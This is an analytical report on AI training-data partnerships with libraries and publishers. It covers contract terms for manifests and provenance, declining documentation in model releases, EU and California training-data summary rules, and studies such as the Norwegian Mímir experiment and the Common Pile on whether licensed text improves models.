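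The protocol is more useful for pretraining where it deals with exceptions. *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) gives minimum conditions for models that learn from many sources. After the archive gives notice, the developer must not use the archive's material in any new training run and must remove it from search indexes on request. The developer must also provide clear documentation and share some benefit with the archive. Lo accepts that no company is likely to destroy a large commercial model because one archive has changed its mind.

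A group of institutions has adopted a looser version of these ideas in the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026). According to WashU Libraries, the statement grew out of a meeting of the Association of Research Libraries with representatives from more than 42 institutions. It covers unique collections, such as manuscripts and rare books, and runs for 12 months from 3 April 2026. Institutions that endorse it agree to refuse broad commercial training by default where they can't keep provenance and control, but each can still approve any request.

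Two commitments in the *Statement of Shared Practice* seem especially relevant to Oxford's case. The institutions agree to keep money for digitisation and permission to train in separate agreements. If Oxford had done this, it would have had a document specifically about training, and announcing the project without mentioning training would have been harder. The *Statement* also encourages institutions to avoid secrecy terms that would stop them from telling each other what kinds of requests they receive. The commitments cover only new requests, so they wouldn't have changed Oxford's existing agreement even if the Bodleian had signed.

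### What a contract would need to say

A partner's records would carry over into the developer's corpus if the agreement provided for a manifest, preserved identifiers, notice of corrections, a right to inspect and permission to disclose.

A manifest is a list of every document delivered, with its identifier, its version and a fingerprint of its contents. The entry for one of the Bodleian's dissertations might include the library's identifier, the scan date, the rights status and when that status was last checked, and a SHA-256 fingerprint of each file. A manifest takes up little storage.

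For scanned books, the manifest needs to cover both the images and the text. The Bodleian's project compares conventional OCR with the newer models behind ChatGPT and similar products. Two programs will rarely produce exactly the same text from one page, so if OpenAI made its own transcription from the scans, its text would not match the fingerprints of the text the Bodleian later publishes. The manifest should therefore also identify the software that produced each transcription.

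A list of what the library delivered doesn't show what the model was trained on. The developer might remove duplicates, reject badly scanned pages, or drop every dissertation in Latin because it wants only English. The contract should therefore require a second list, in which the developer records whether each document was used and, if not, the stage at which it was removed.

This second list is harder to produce than the first. Jia and colleagues note that existing tools for tracking data through training require people to add information by hand, and that developers may not want to reveal how they filter their data. They suggest building the record-keeping into software that developers already use. A contract could also require less information, since for most purposes a library needs to know only which of its documents reached the final corpus, not which filter removed the others or why.

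Either list is useful only if the identifiers are preserved. A library can deliver a barcode or a DOI with each text, but a developer can easily discard it before training. The contract therefore has to require the developer to keep the identifier attached when it cleans the text, splits it into pieces or mixes it with other sources.

The library also needs to already have identifiers for its items. Lo divides archival material into three levels: fully described items with their own persistent identifiers, material with only a box and folder number, and material with little more than a record that the archive received it. The Bodleian's dissertations had handwritten catalogue cards, which the project was also scanning, and it was testing whether AI could turn them into usable records. A library in this position would do well to finish the catalogue before it hands over the scans, or at least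 give every item a temporary number that it can later match to the catalogue.

A notice of correction should identify the document, the old and new versions, and the reason for the change. A retracted paper, a misread word and a book that turns out to be in copyright need different responses, so the contract should also specify what the developer must do and by when. Because retraining a finished model costs so much, in most cases it would be reasonable to require only that the developer use the new version, or omit the document, in the next training run. Lo's right to stop covers the most serious cases, in which an archive withdraws material altogether.

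A right to inspect lets the institution check whether the developer has done all this. Lo's version covers how the developer handles the archive's material and, "where feasible", evidence of which items it used and for what purpose. The developer would normally provide this through written reports, signed statements and remote reviews. On-site visits would be reserved for higher-risk uses or unresolved concerns.

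A developer might well agree to these modest demands, but a written report is only as reliable as the person who writes it. A stronger clause would let the institution, or an auditor it trusts, choose a few hundred identifiers from the manifest and ask the developer to find each one in the stored corpus. The developer wouldn't have to show anyone the rest of its data. This would work only if the developer had kept the corpus or at least its fingerprints, so the contract should specify how long to keep them. Some of Lo's other standard conditions require a developer to delete material by a fixed date and not to share it outside the project team, so an institution that wants an audit would have to make exceptions for fingerprints and auditors.

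The institution may be unable to share what it finds unless the contract permits disclosure. The contract should allow both sides to publish the manifest and state that the text was used for pretraining, regardless of any legal duty the developer already has to describe its training data. The price could remain secret. News organisations or publishers might object that a full list of articles reveals something about their business, but a library would probably lose little by publishing a list of old dissertations.

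### Which agreements contain these terms

| Term | Known arrangements | Librarians' model terms |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Harvard's open release has a record for every volume. No known agreement makes a developer record what it used. | Lo requires a record of the items used for training. |
| Preserved identifiers | Harvard supplies barcodes and Wikimedia Enterprise supplies revision numbers. No known agreement makes a developer keep them. | Lo requires item-level tracing, with persistent identifiers at the highest level. |
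| Notice of corrections | Wikimedia Enterprise notifies subscribers of changed, deleted and hidden text. | Lo includes a right to stop further use. |
| Right to inspect | None known. | Lo includes written reports and remote reviews. |
| Permission to disclose | Oxford and Boston can publish the scans. No known agreement lets the institution publish what the developer used. | Institutions that endorse the *Statement of Shared Practice* try to avoid some secrecy terms. |

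A clause described as "none known" may still exist. The unpublished contracts with Wiley or Taylor & Francis could contain any of these terms, and News Corp's lawyers may well have negotiated a right to audit. But a secret clause doesn't help researchers find out what a model learned from, and an institution negotiating its first deal can't copy it.

In the known arrangements, the supplier provides the records and the developer decides what happens to them afterwards. A developer could keep all of the metadata that Cargnelutti and colleagues released in its final corpus, or delete everything except the text. As far as is publicly known, partnerships currently offer better records but don't require developers to keep any of them.

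### Open release and control

Some people think libraries shouldn't set conditions at all. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* criticises institutions for letting their discomfort with AI turn into restrictions on who may use a collection and for what purpose. It originally cited the National Library of the Netherlands, which had seemed to favour a government-backed language model over commercial developers. The author later corrected this example. The library gives the Dutch project only public domain material, and it restricts commercial use of copyrighted works, apparently because publishers and royalty-collecting organisations demanded it.

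This is a reasonable objection to conditions on what a text may be used for. A library that decides which companies deserve to read its public domain books is taking on a role that libraries have traditionally avoided. But the objection is much weaker against the five terms above. A manifest or a correction notice doesn't stop anyone from using a text, and a duty to keep identifiers applies equally to a start-up, a university and OpenAI.

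Open release leaves a library with little to bargain with. A contract binds only the company that signs it. Once the Bodleian has published its scans, other developers can download them without promising to keep any records, and OpenAI itself could do the same to avoid the contract's terms. Lo said in his talk that institutions can still control only what isn't yet open or digitised.

A library can offer developers early access to its scans before it publishes them. OpenAI had the Bodleian's material well before the public did, and a developer that pays for scanning can usually expect to get the files first. The library could grant early access only to developers that agree to return a list of the documents they used, and then publish the list with the scans. It would keep its commitment to open access, and the public would have a record of at least the first company's use. Compiling the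 list would take the developer some extra work, but much less than scanning the books.

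## Does the record of sources survive into the finished model's documentation?

A developer can keep every identifier that a partner supplies and still publish none of them. Outsiders learn about a model's training data mainly from the technical report that the developer releases with it and from a shorter document called a model card. The European Union and California now also require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Few of these documents name the sources of the text in any detail, and in several model families the later reports give less information than the earlier ones.

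### An audit of 41 open releases

The best evidence on how documentation changes from one release to the next is an October 2026 audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026). It examined 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is a single release or a group of model sizes that the developer documented together. Of these, 27 were open-weight, meaning their parameters are public, and 14 were fully open, meaning their developers also published training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. The audit did not cover closed models such as GPT-6.

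Islam and Zaman scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no indicators. Most of these cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it, what the finished corpus contains and how much computing power training took. They used ChatGPT for a first pass through the documents, and then both checked every score. The second researcher could see the first one's decisions, so the audit has no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

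Open-weight entries met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average, and fully open entries met 16.07. The best open-weight entry scored 10 and the worst fully open one scored 14. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a developer that publishes its code and data automatically meets some of the requirements.

Ten of the families had more than one release, which gave 24 pairs of successive entries. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed level in seven.

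| Family | Type | Scores out of 24, in order of release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (from LLM360) | Fully open | 17, 15 |
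| Marin | Fully open | 16, 16 |

Five of the seven open-weight families ended with a lower score than they started with. Some of the declines may exaggerate the trend because a few entries are side branches, such as the last Phi entry, a small model that also handles images and sound. OLMo 3 scored the same as OLMo 2, although it gained three points and lost three others.

A developer's score could fall even if it withdrew and changed nothing, because Islam and Zaman gave credit for earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied. This rule is strict but reasonable, because models that share a name weren't necessarily trained on the same text. As an easy remedy, Islam and Zaman suggest that each new report list the earlier descriptions that still apply.

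No entry met the requirement on outside access to the data, even though anyone can download the training data of several fully open models. To earn the point, a developer has to name an independent organisation with direct access, and a public download link apparently isn't enough. No entry met the requirement on test overlap either. To meet that one, a developer has to give an overlap figure for every capability test whose results it reports. Both zeros are therefore partly due to demanding criteria.

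For the indicator closest to data partnerships, a developer earns the point by naming its five largest sources of licensed data or by stating that it used none. Only one open-weight entry, Microsoft's Phi-3, earned the point, and Phi-4 later lost it. Of the 14 fully open entries, 13 earned it, probably in most cases by stating that they used no licensed data, since developers can seldom republish text they have licensed. The audit therefore offers very few examples, if any, of a developer that bought text from partners and then named them.

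### What happened to Llama's list of sources

Meta's documentation of its Llama models became less specific about sources after the first model. In 2023, Meta published the full training mixture for the first Llama: 67% Common Crawl, 15% C4, 4.5% each from the code site GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from the research archive arXiv, and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it described the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave proportions again, but by type of content: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

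| Release | How Meta described the sources | Acquisition score, out of 7 | Processing score, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Seven sources, with shares | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | A mix of public sources | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Four types of content, with shares | 0 | 3 |

Meta documented its data processing better for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2. The Llama 3.1 report explains what Meta did to the text, why, and how, including its use of a language detector that covers 176 languages. It gives much less information about where the data came from.

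Naming a model's sources lets readers apply what is already known about those sources to the model. Meta said that C4 made up 15% of Llama 1's mixture, so Dodge and colleagues' findings about C4's machine-translated patents and "bad words" filter apply to a known share of that model's training data. Readers can't do the same for Llama 3.1's "general knowledge" category. If Meta had licensed a newspaper's archive for that model, the articles would presumably have gone into this category, and readers couldn't tell they were there.

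Islam and Zaman did not investigate why developers disclose less. One likely reason is competition, because a good data mixture is valuable to rivals. Another is the risk of lawsuits, since naming a source gives its owner a specific use to challenge. Both reasons are weaker for a library's public domain books or a publisher that has already agreed to the use. A developer could name such partners with little risk, even if it preferred not to disclose the rest of its corpus.

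### Closed models

For closed models, the main evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build, test and distribute their main model. Islam and Zaman took their 24 indicators from it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

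The fall from 58 to 40 is not a like-for-like comparison, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. But most companies scored in both years also did worse. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

The index has two indicators on licensed data, one for disclosing the five largest sources and one for disclosing how the developer paid for them. A company can earn the second point by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose the terms. This is a sensible rule for a test of transparency, but it means a company can get a full score while the terms stay secret, as they already do in most of these deals.

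IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This wide range suggests that how much a company discloses depends largely on how much it cares about disclosure. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists all the models in that edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which are now several generations old. The summaries that the European Union requires are more recent.

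### What the EU asks about scraped and licensed data

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

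The amount of detail depends on how the text reached the developer.

| How the developer got the data | What it has to publish |
|---|---|
| A large free public dataset | The name and a link |
| A smaller free public dataset | A general description |
| Its own crawler | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the types of content and site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
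| A commercial licence from the rightsholders | Whether it has any such licences, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio |
| A private dataset from someone else | The name if it is publicly known, and otherwise a general description |

A developer may describe licensed data in much less detail than scraped data. A big company may have to list many thousands of websites it scraped for text, while small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed text, a company ticks a box for "yes" and another for "text". It doesn't have to name any publishers, give the number of documents or say when it received them.

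The European Commission explains that licensed data needs less disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. That is a fair argument for a company like News Corp, which already knows that OpenAI has its articles. It is weaker for individual authors whose publishers sign on their behalf, such as the academics who were surprised by Taylor & Francis's deal. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) analysed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents on copyright and AI. None created a general duty to inform authors, by crediting them, that a developer had trained on their works.

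The argument doesn't help researchers either, although the Commission lists research as one of the purposes of the summary. A researcher studying why a model answers medical questions well would benefit from knowing that its developer had licensed a medical publisher's journals.

Even an openly released dataset can go unnamed, because a public dataset counts as "large" only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Harvard's 242 billion tokens would pass this threshold only if the developer used less than about 8 trillion tokens of public text in total. A developer that combined the Harvard books with the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb could therefore describe them generally as "digitised books" without naming Harvard.

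The law allows a developer to say more. Each part of the form has a box for additional comments, where the developer could name its partners and link to their manifests if its contracts permit it.

### What developers have filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is seven pages long. Under large public datasets, OpenAI names only Common Crawl and doesn't identify the snapshots it used. In the form's section for listing crawled domains, OpenAI instead describes kinds of site, including research and patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". It gives the period of its own crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, which starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Perhaps the dates cover material someone else collected earlier, but OpenAI doesn't explain them in the summary.

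The question about commercial licences offers two answers, yes and no, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explains that its partnerships "may include" the right to display a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives and metadata, or both. Readers can't tell from this whether any particular partner's text went into GPT-6 Astra's training data. The answer may be less informative than an earlier one. In July 2026, Maynard compared several companies' summaries on a personal website and recorded OpenAI as answering "yes" to the same question, although that comparison could have simplified a similar answer.

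Oxford's scans might belong in the category for private datasets from other third parties, because the works are out of copyright and have no rightsholder to license them. OpenAI says it obtained datasets in this category. It entered "N/A" for those that are publicly known and described the rest as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The summary came out a few weeks before the news reports about Oxford, and it isn't public whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the library's material.

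Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Companies published many more as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of 7 August, no company had listed the websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl had not given the version, so nobody could look up which pages were in their data.

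In practice, then, companies describe scraped data almost as poorly as licensed data. A company that leaves out its crawled domains is ignoring a requirement, and the AI Office could order it to add them, but the rules allow companies to leave out the names of their licensed partners.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page had 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one. Those 46 included several of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM had the top score in the transparency index. The lab warns that summaries can be very hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Every summary it had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The best marks went to Pleias, a French developer and one of Wikimedia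 Enterprise's named partners, and to publicly backed projects such as Switzerland's Apertus. The grades are the lab's own judgements, but they at least show that developers can fill in the form well.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security. However, the Commission has said that the office won't check whether a developer used a specific work. Stricter enforcement could therefore produce the missing lists of domains, but not a list of a library's books or a publisher's articles.

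### California's AB 2013

The California law AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post documentation about their training data. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI laws, the documentation must include the sources or owners of the datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that developers must state whether datasets are under copyright, in the public domain, purchased or licensed, and when they collected the data.

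As written, California's rules require more disclosure than the EU's about licensed data and less about scraped data. They don't require a list of scraped domains, but they do require developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets, with no exception for licensed ones. A developer that bought a publisher's archive would therefore seem to have to identify the publisher.

California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires only "a high-level summary of the datasets". An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to describe each dataset, including its source or owner and whether they had purchased or licensed it, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Because the final law lets developers summarize all their datasets together, a company can write that its sources include "licensed content from third parties" and plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

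The first filings described the training data as a whole rather than each dataset. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, and Anthropic's as a numbered list with more explanation of each. Neither company identified the specific datasets it used. QuillBot, which makes writing software, organised its filing, *AI Models and Training Data*, as answers to plain questions, including how it acquired its data. This format is easier for ordinary readers, but the question about acquisition still covers all the training data together.

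Goodwin expects other developers to copy OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make this level of detail the norm. Developers have little reason to do more. An article on the legal site Mondaq notes that the law sets no specific penalty for companies that don't comply.

### Could partners' manifests make a list of works possible?

Some lawmakers want much more detail. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would make developers document the copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers cannot list these works one by one.

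For scraped text, this objection is largely correct. Copyright covers most original writing automatically, so a complete list would include forum posts, recipes and product reviews as well as novels. One page may contain several works, such as an article, a quoted poem and 50 readers' comments, and a crawler's record rarely identifies the owner of any of them. No developer could work out who owns each piece of text in a corpus of hundreds of millions of pages.

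But a list of *documents* is much easier to produce than a list of works. FineWeb's records already include the address of every page, so people who run a website can search for their site. A developer that keeps the addresses through its own filtering could offer the same search for its final corpus. Similarly, the European Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. Searching by address wouldn't help a novelist whose book is on a pirate site at an unknown address, but it would answer many other questions.

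The objection is much weaker for text from partners. A publisher already knows which articles it sold, and its manifest could identify each one by DOI, title and author. The developer could then combine the manifest with its record of which items passed its filters to produce a list of works used in training. The list would miss some works, such as the agency stories in a newspaper or the separate plays in an anthology, but it would still be useful.

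A manifest could even help identify sources in the scraped part of the corpus. If a publisher supplies clean copies of its articles, the developer can compare them with its crawled pages and find many of the unauthorised copies. It could then add those pages to the manifest under the right title and owner.

However, manifests cover the works for which a copyright list is least needed. Nobody owns the copyright in most of the library books that developers have received, and publishers that sell their archives have already agreed to the use and been paid. The owners who most want to know whether a developer used their work are generally those who never made a deal, and their work is in the part of the corpus without a manifest. Partnerships therefore can't do much for a bill like AB 412 if its purpose is to help people find uses they didn't authorise.

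Authors whose publishers made deals without asking them are an important exception. An academic who has published with Taylor & Francis could search a public manifest for her paper's DOI and ask for a correction if the publisher had supplied an outdated version.

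## Do models trained on licensed or documented text perform better?

A developer that pays for text usually wants a better model, but even a complete manifest of the text doesn't show whether the model improved. People who argue that partnerships improve models tend to conflate three claims. The first is that partners' copies are cleaner than scraped copies of the same works. The second is that partners' collections teach a model things it can't learn from the web. The third, and most ambitious, is that a model trained only on such text can compete with one trained on scraped text. Each could be true without the others. For example, a library's scans might be full of misread words and still contain facts that no website has.

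### Cleaner copies

Penedo and colleagues' comparison of extraction methods for web pages provides good evidence that models perform better when trained on cleaner copies of text. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on copies supplied by a data partner.

Partners can sometimes supply text that is hard to recover any other way. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of public domain and openly licensed text, built by Pleias. Its Wikipedia articles come from files that Wikimedia Enterprise made from the rendered pages, so they include the text that templates insert, which programs working from the source text often lose. This improves the copy, but the team did not measure its effect on a model.

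Scanned text is more doubtful. Pleias corrected OCR errors with OCRonos, a program it built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Langlais and colleagues say OCRonos is generally faithful to the original but can act more like a rewriting tool on badly damaged pages. A model trained on those pages learns from a mix of the original nineteenth-century text and wording generated by a Llama-based model.

### The Norwegian experiment

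The closest thing to a controlled test of partner text comes from Norway. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers demanded compensation if developers used their works to train language models. The culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to help design a payment scheme. The library formed the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

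The library could run this experiment because Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit their works there. It has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Where the scans were too poor or the text was paywalled, it made separate agreements with the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted. The rights holders consented to the research, and the library agreed not to release the models trained on their works.

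The team built a "base" corpus of 40.1 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, code, government documents, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or openly available. The "extended" corpus had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from books and 9.1 billion from newspapers that publishers control. Some of the base corpus also came from libraries, so the study measures the effect of adding publishers' works, not the difference between partner text and scraped text.

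All the models had seven billion parameters. For each corpus, the team trained one model from scratch and another starting from the parameters of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. These four models trained for the same number of steps, about 268 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned a copy of each on nearly 5,000 written instructions. It tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks grouped into nine skills, each worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 900.

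| Starting point | Base | Extended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, then instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| From Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From Mistral 7B, then instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The publishers' works made a clear difference to a model trained from scratch but almost none to one already trained on a large corpus. Mistral 7B scored 448.0 with no additional Norwegian training, slightly more than the from-scratch model trained on the whole extended corpus.

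De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. Additional text may matter less to a model that has already seen a great deal of it, or Mistral's developer may have already trained the model on similar works, possibly including some of the same ones. Nobody outside the company can check, because it did not publish the training data. The researchers call this a notable flaw in their design and say they should have started from a fully open model such as OLMo.

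### Newspapers, books and fiction

To find out which works mattered, the team continued training nine copies of the from-scratch base model, each on a different selection of the publishers' works.

| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% |
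| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone did nearly as well as any combination. The paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the score, but its detailed results show that translated books also lowered it.

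The results by skill give only weak support to the idea that publishers' works teach a model new facts. Newspapers raised the score for Norwegian language, which covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, from 38.3 to 58.2, and the score for translation from 41.6 to 52.9. Together these gains were larger than the model's overall improvement because some other skills got worse. The world knowledge score rose only from 41.1 to 41.6, and none of the nine selections took it above 41.9. The extended model trained from scratch did somewhat better, at 43.4, but among the models that started from Mistral, the extended one scored lower than the base one. The newspapers seem mostly to have taught correct Norwegian, which makes sense for edited text.

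Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied, and that model had the highest score of any for variation and readability. But no task involved writing a story or following a plot, and the researchers say such tests are needed. The fiction result would therefore be a poor reason to pay novelists less than journalists.

### How far to trust the Norwegian results

In the main comparison, the extended corpus had 42 billion more words than the base corpus, but only 27.2 billion of them, about two-thirds, came from publishers. The team had kept the proportions of the different languages roughly fixed, so adding Norwegian text meant adding more of everything else. The amount of code doubled and Wikipedia text nearly tripled.

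The nine selections avoid this problem, but each of those models got 10,000 extra training steps, about 42 billion tokens, while the base model they were compared with got none. Some of the 6.4% gain from newspapers could therefore have come from longer training. A fair control would have been a tenth copy with the same extra training on more open text.

Comparisons among the nine models are safer because they all had the same extra training, but the selections they were trained on differed in size. Fiction and translated books were the two smallest, so the models trained on them repeated the text about five times as often as the model trained on the full set of books and newspapers, which may have hurt their performance. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the newspaper selection was also fairly small.

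The team trained only one model for each condition, so it couldn't measure how much the score would vary between runs on the same text. A gap as small as the one between 427.3 and 427.9 is probably meaningless. The 32-point advantage of newspapers over fiction is much harder to dismiss. The study is decent evidence that edited newspaper text helps a model trained from scratch in a language with little good text, but weak evidence for the exact size of the benefit.

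The catalogue also helped the team separate translations from Norwegian originals, because most of the library's records gave a book's original language. Few records gave the genre, so the team had to train a classifier, which was 98% accurate, to separate fiction from the rest. A developer with crawled books and no catalogue would have had to infer both the original language and the genre.

After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had allowed their newspapers into the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained new models for public release. These performed about as well as the originals.

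### Licence checks in the Common Pile

Mímir added partner text to web text. A stricter test leaves out ordinary scraped text altogether, and *The Common Pile v0.1* is the most careful attempt at this in English. The corpus contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions, library books and video transcripts. Much of it came from public archives and bulk downloads, without any special arrangement with an institution, so the corpus is better evidence about openly licensed text than about partnerships.

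The team worried most about "licence laundering", in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to give. It accepted a source only when confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply only to a photograph on the page, so people then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. For video, the team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material. It also removed wikis that appeared to consist of copied song lyrics or transcripts.

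These checks go well beyond reading a licence field, and they led the Common Pile team to reject some sources that other open corpora use. The team excluded OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because of errors in its licence information, but Common Corpus relies on it for most of its scientific text. The team also rejected text written by language models, because it was unclear whether anyone could license it, while Pleias used Llama to repair old scans.

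### Comma and its rivals

The Common Pile team first compared several corpora at small scale, training 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same design and settings on 28 billion tokens from each. The team's own corpus, after filtering and reweighting, produced better results on every test than three other openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus. It also produced better results on most tests than the Pile, which contains unlicensed text.

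The model trained on FineWeb, the scraped corpus, scored best on most tests. The Common Pile model did better on MMLU and ARC, which consist largely of school and academic questions, but clearly worse on several tests of everyday common sense. This is probably because the Common Pile has many research papers but few of the personal blogs, tutorials and sports pages that help with one of the common-sense tests. These results are the best evidence that documented text can teach a model some things better than web text can.

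The team then trained two larger models, Comma 1T and Comma 2T, with seven billion parameters each. Comma 1T, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was particularly good at code. Comma 2T, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and other models trained on that many.

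These comparisons are less tightly controlled than the small one. The rival models dated from 2023 and 2024, while Comma was finished in 2025 and benefited from newer training methods, such as saving the best sources for the end of training and averaging ten late versions of the model. However, Comma 2T repeated some sources up to 16 times, far more than the four or so passes that earlier research found harmless. The team thinks a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

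Comma, a model trained only on openly licensed text, could compete with models that were one or two years old but not with the best models of its own time. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. Qwen3.5 has since replaced it, so the gap between Comma and current models is now larger. Most of this difference could be due to the amount of training rather than the kind of text, but a developer restricted to open text can't easily close the gap because it would run out of text.

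### Common Corpus

Common Corpus depends much more on cultural institutions. Its "Open Culture" section contains 886 billion tokens, or 44% of the total, from books, newspapers and periodicals supplied by libraries and archives. The documents are out of copyright, and many date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries or earlier. The corpus also overlaps little with the web. When Pleias compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, the two shared less than 2% of pages.

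Pleias trained two small models on the corpus. Their results are uneven, although Pleias reports that they perform comparably to other models of their size.

| Test | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | XGLM 1.7B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar in many languages (MultiBLiMP) | 79.7% | 79.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story (XStoryCloze) | 52.6% | 59.4% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
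| Choosing a cause or an effect (XCOPA) | 54.1% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 51.8% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The Pleias model is as good at grammar as Google's Gemma, but only slightly better than guessing on the other two tests. This is similar to the Norwegian result, in which edited text mainly improved the model's command of the language. The models in the table differ in much more than their data, so the results don't show that library text is bad for reasoning. But a corpus that is almost half old books and newspapers has not yet produced a model that competes with current ones. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus on its own is large enough only for small models.

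### Soofi S and its licensed newspapers

Soofi S, a 2026 model, involved a more typical purchase of text. A group of German research institutes and companies built it with government money and trained it on about 27 trillion tokens, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of its sources are publicly available. The exception is a set of 193 million articles from 916 newspapers and trade publications, dated 2010 to 2025, under a commercial licence from Genios, a German press archive.

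Unlike most developers that buy text, the Soofi team named the seller, Genios. It also published Genios's share of the training mixture and the number of articles from each of the ten largest newspapers. The model was trained on the archive about twice in the first stage, for an estimated total of 300 billion tokens. That is 1.3% of all the text in that stage, but 18% of the German text.

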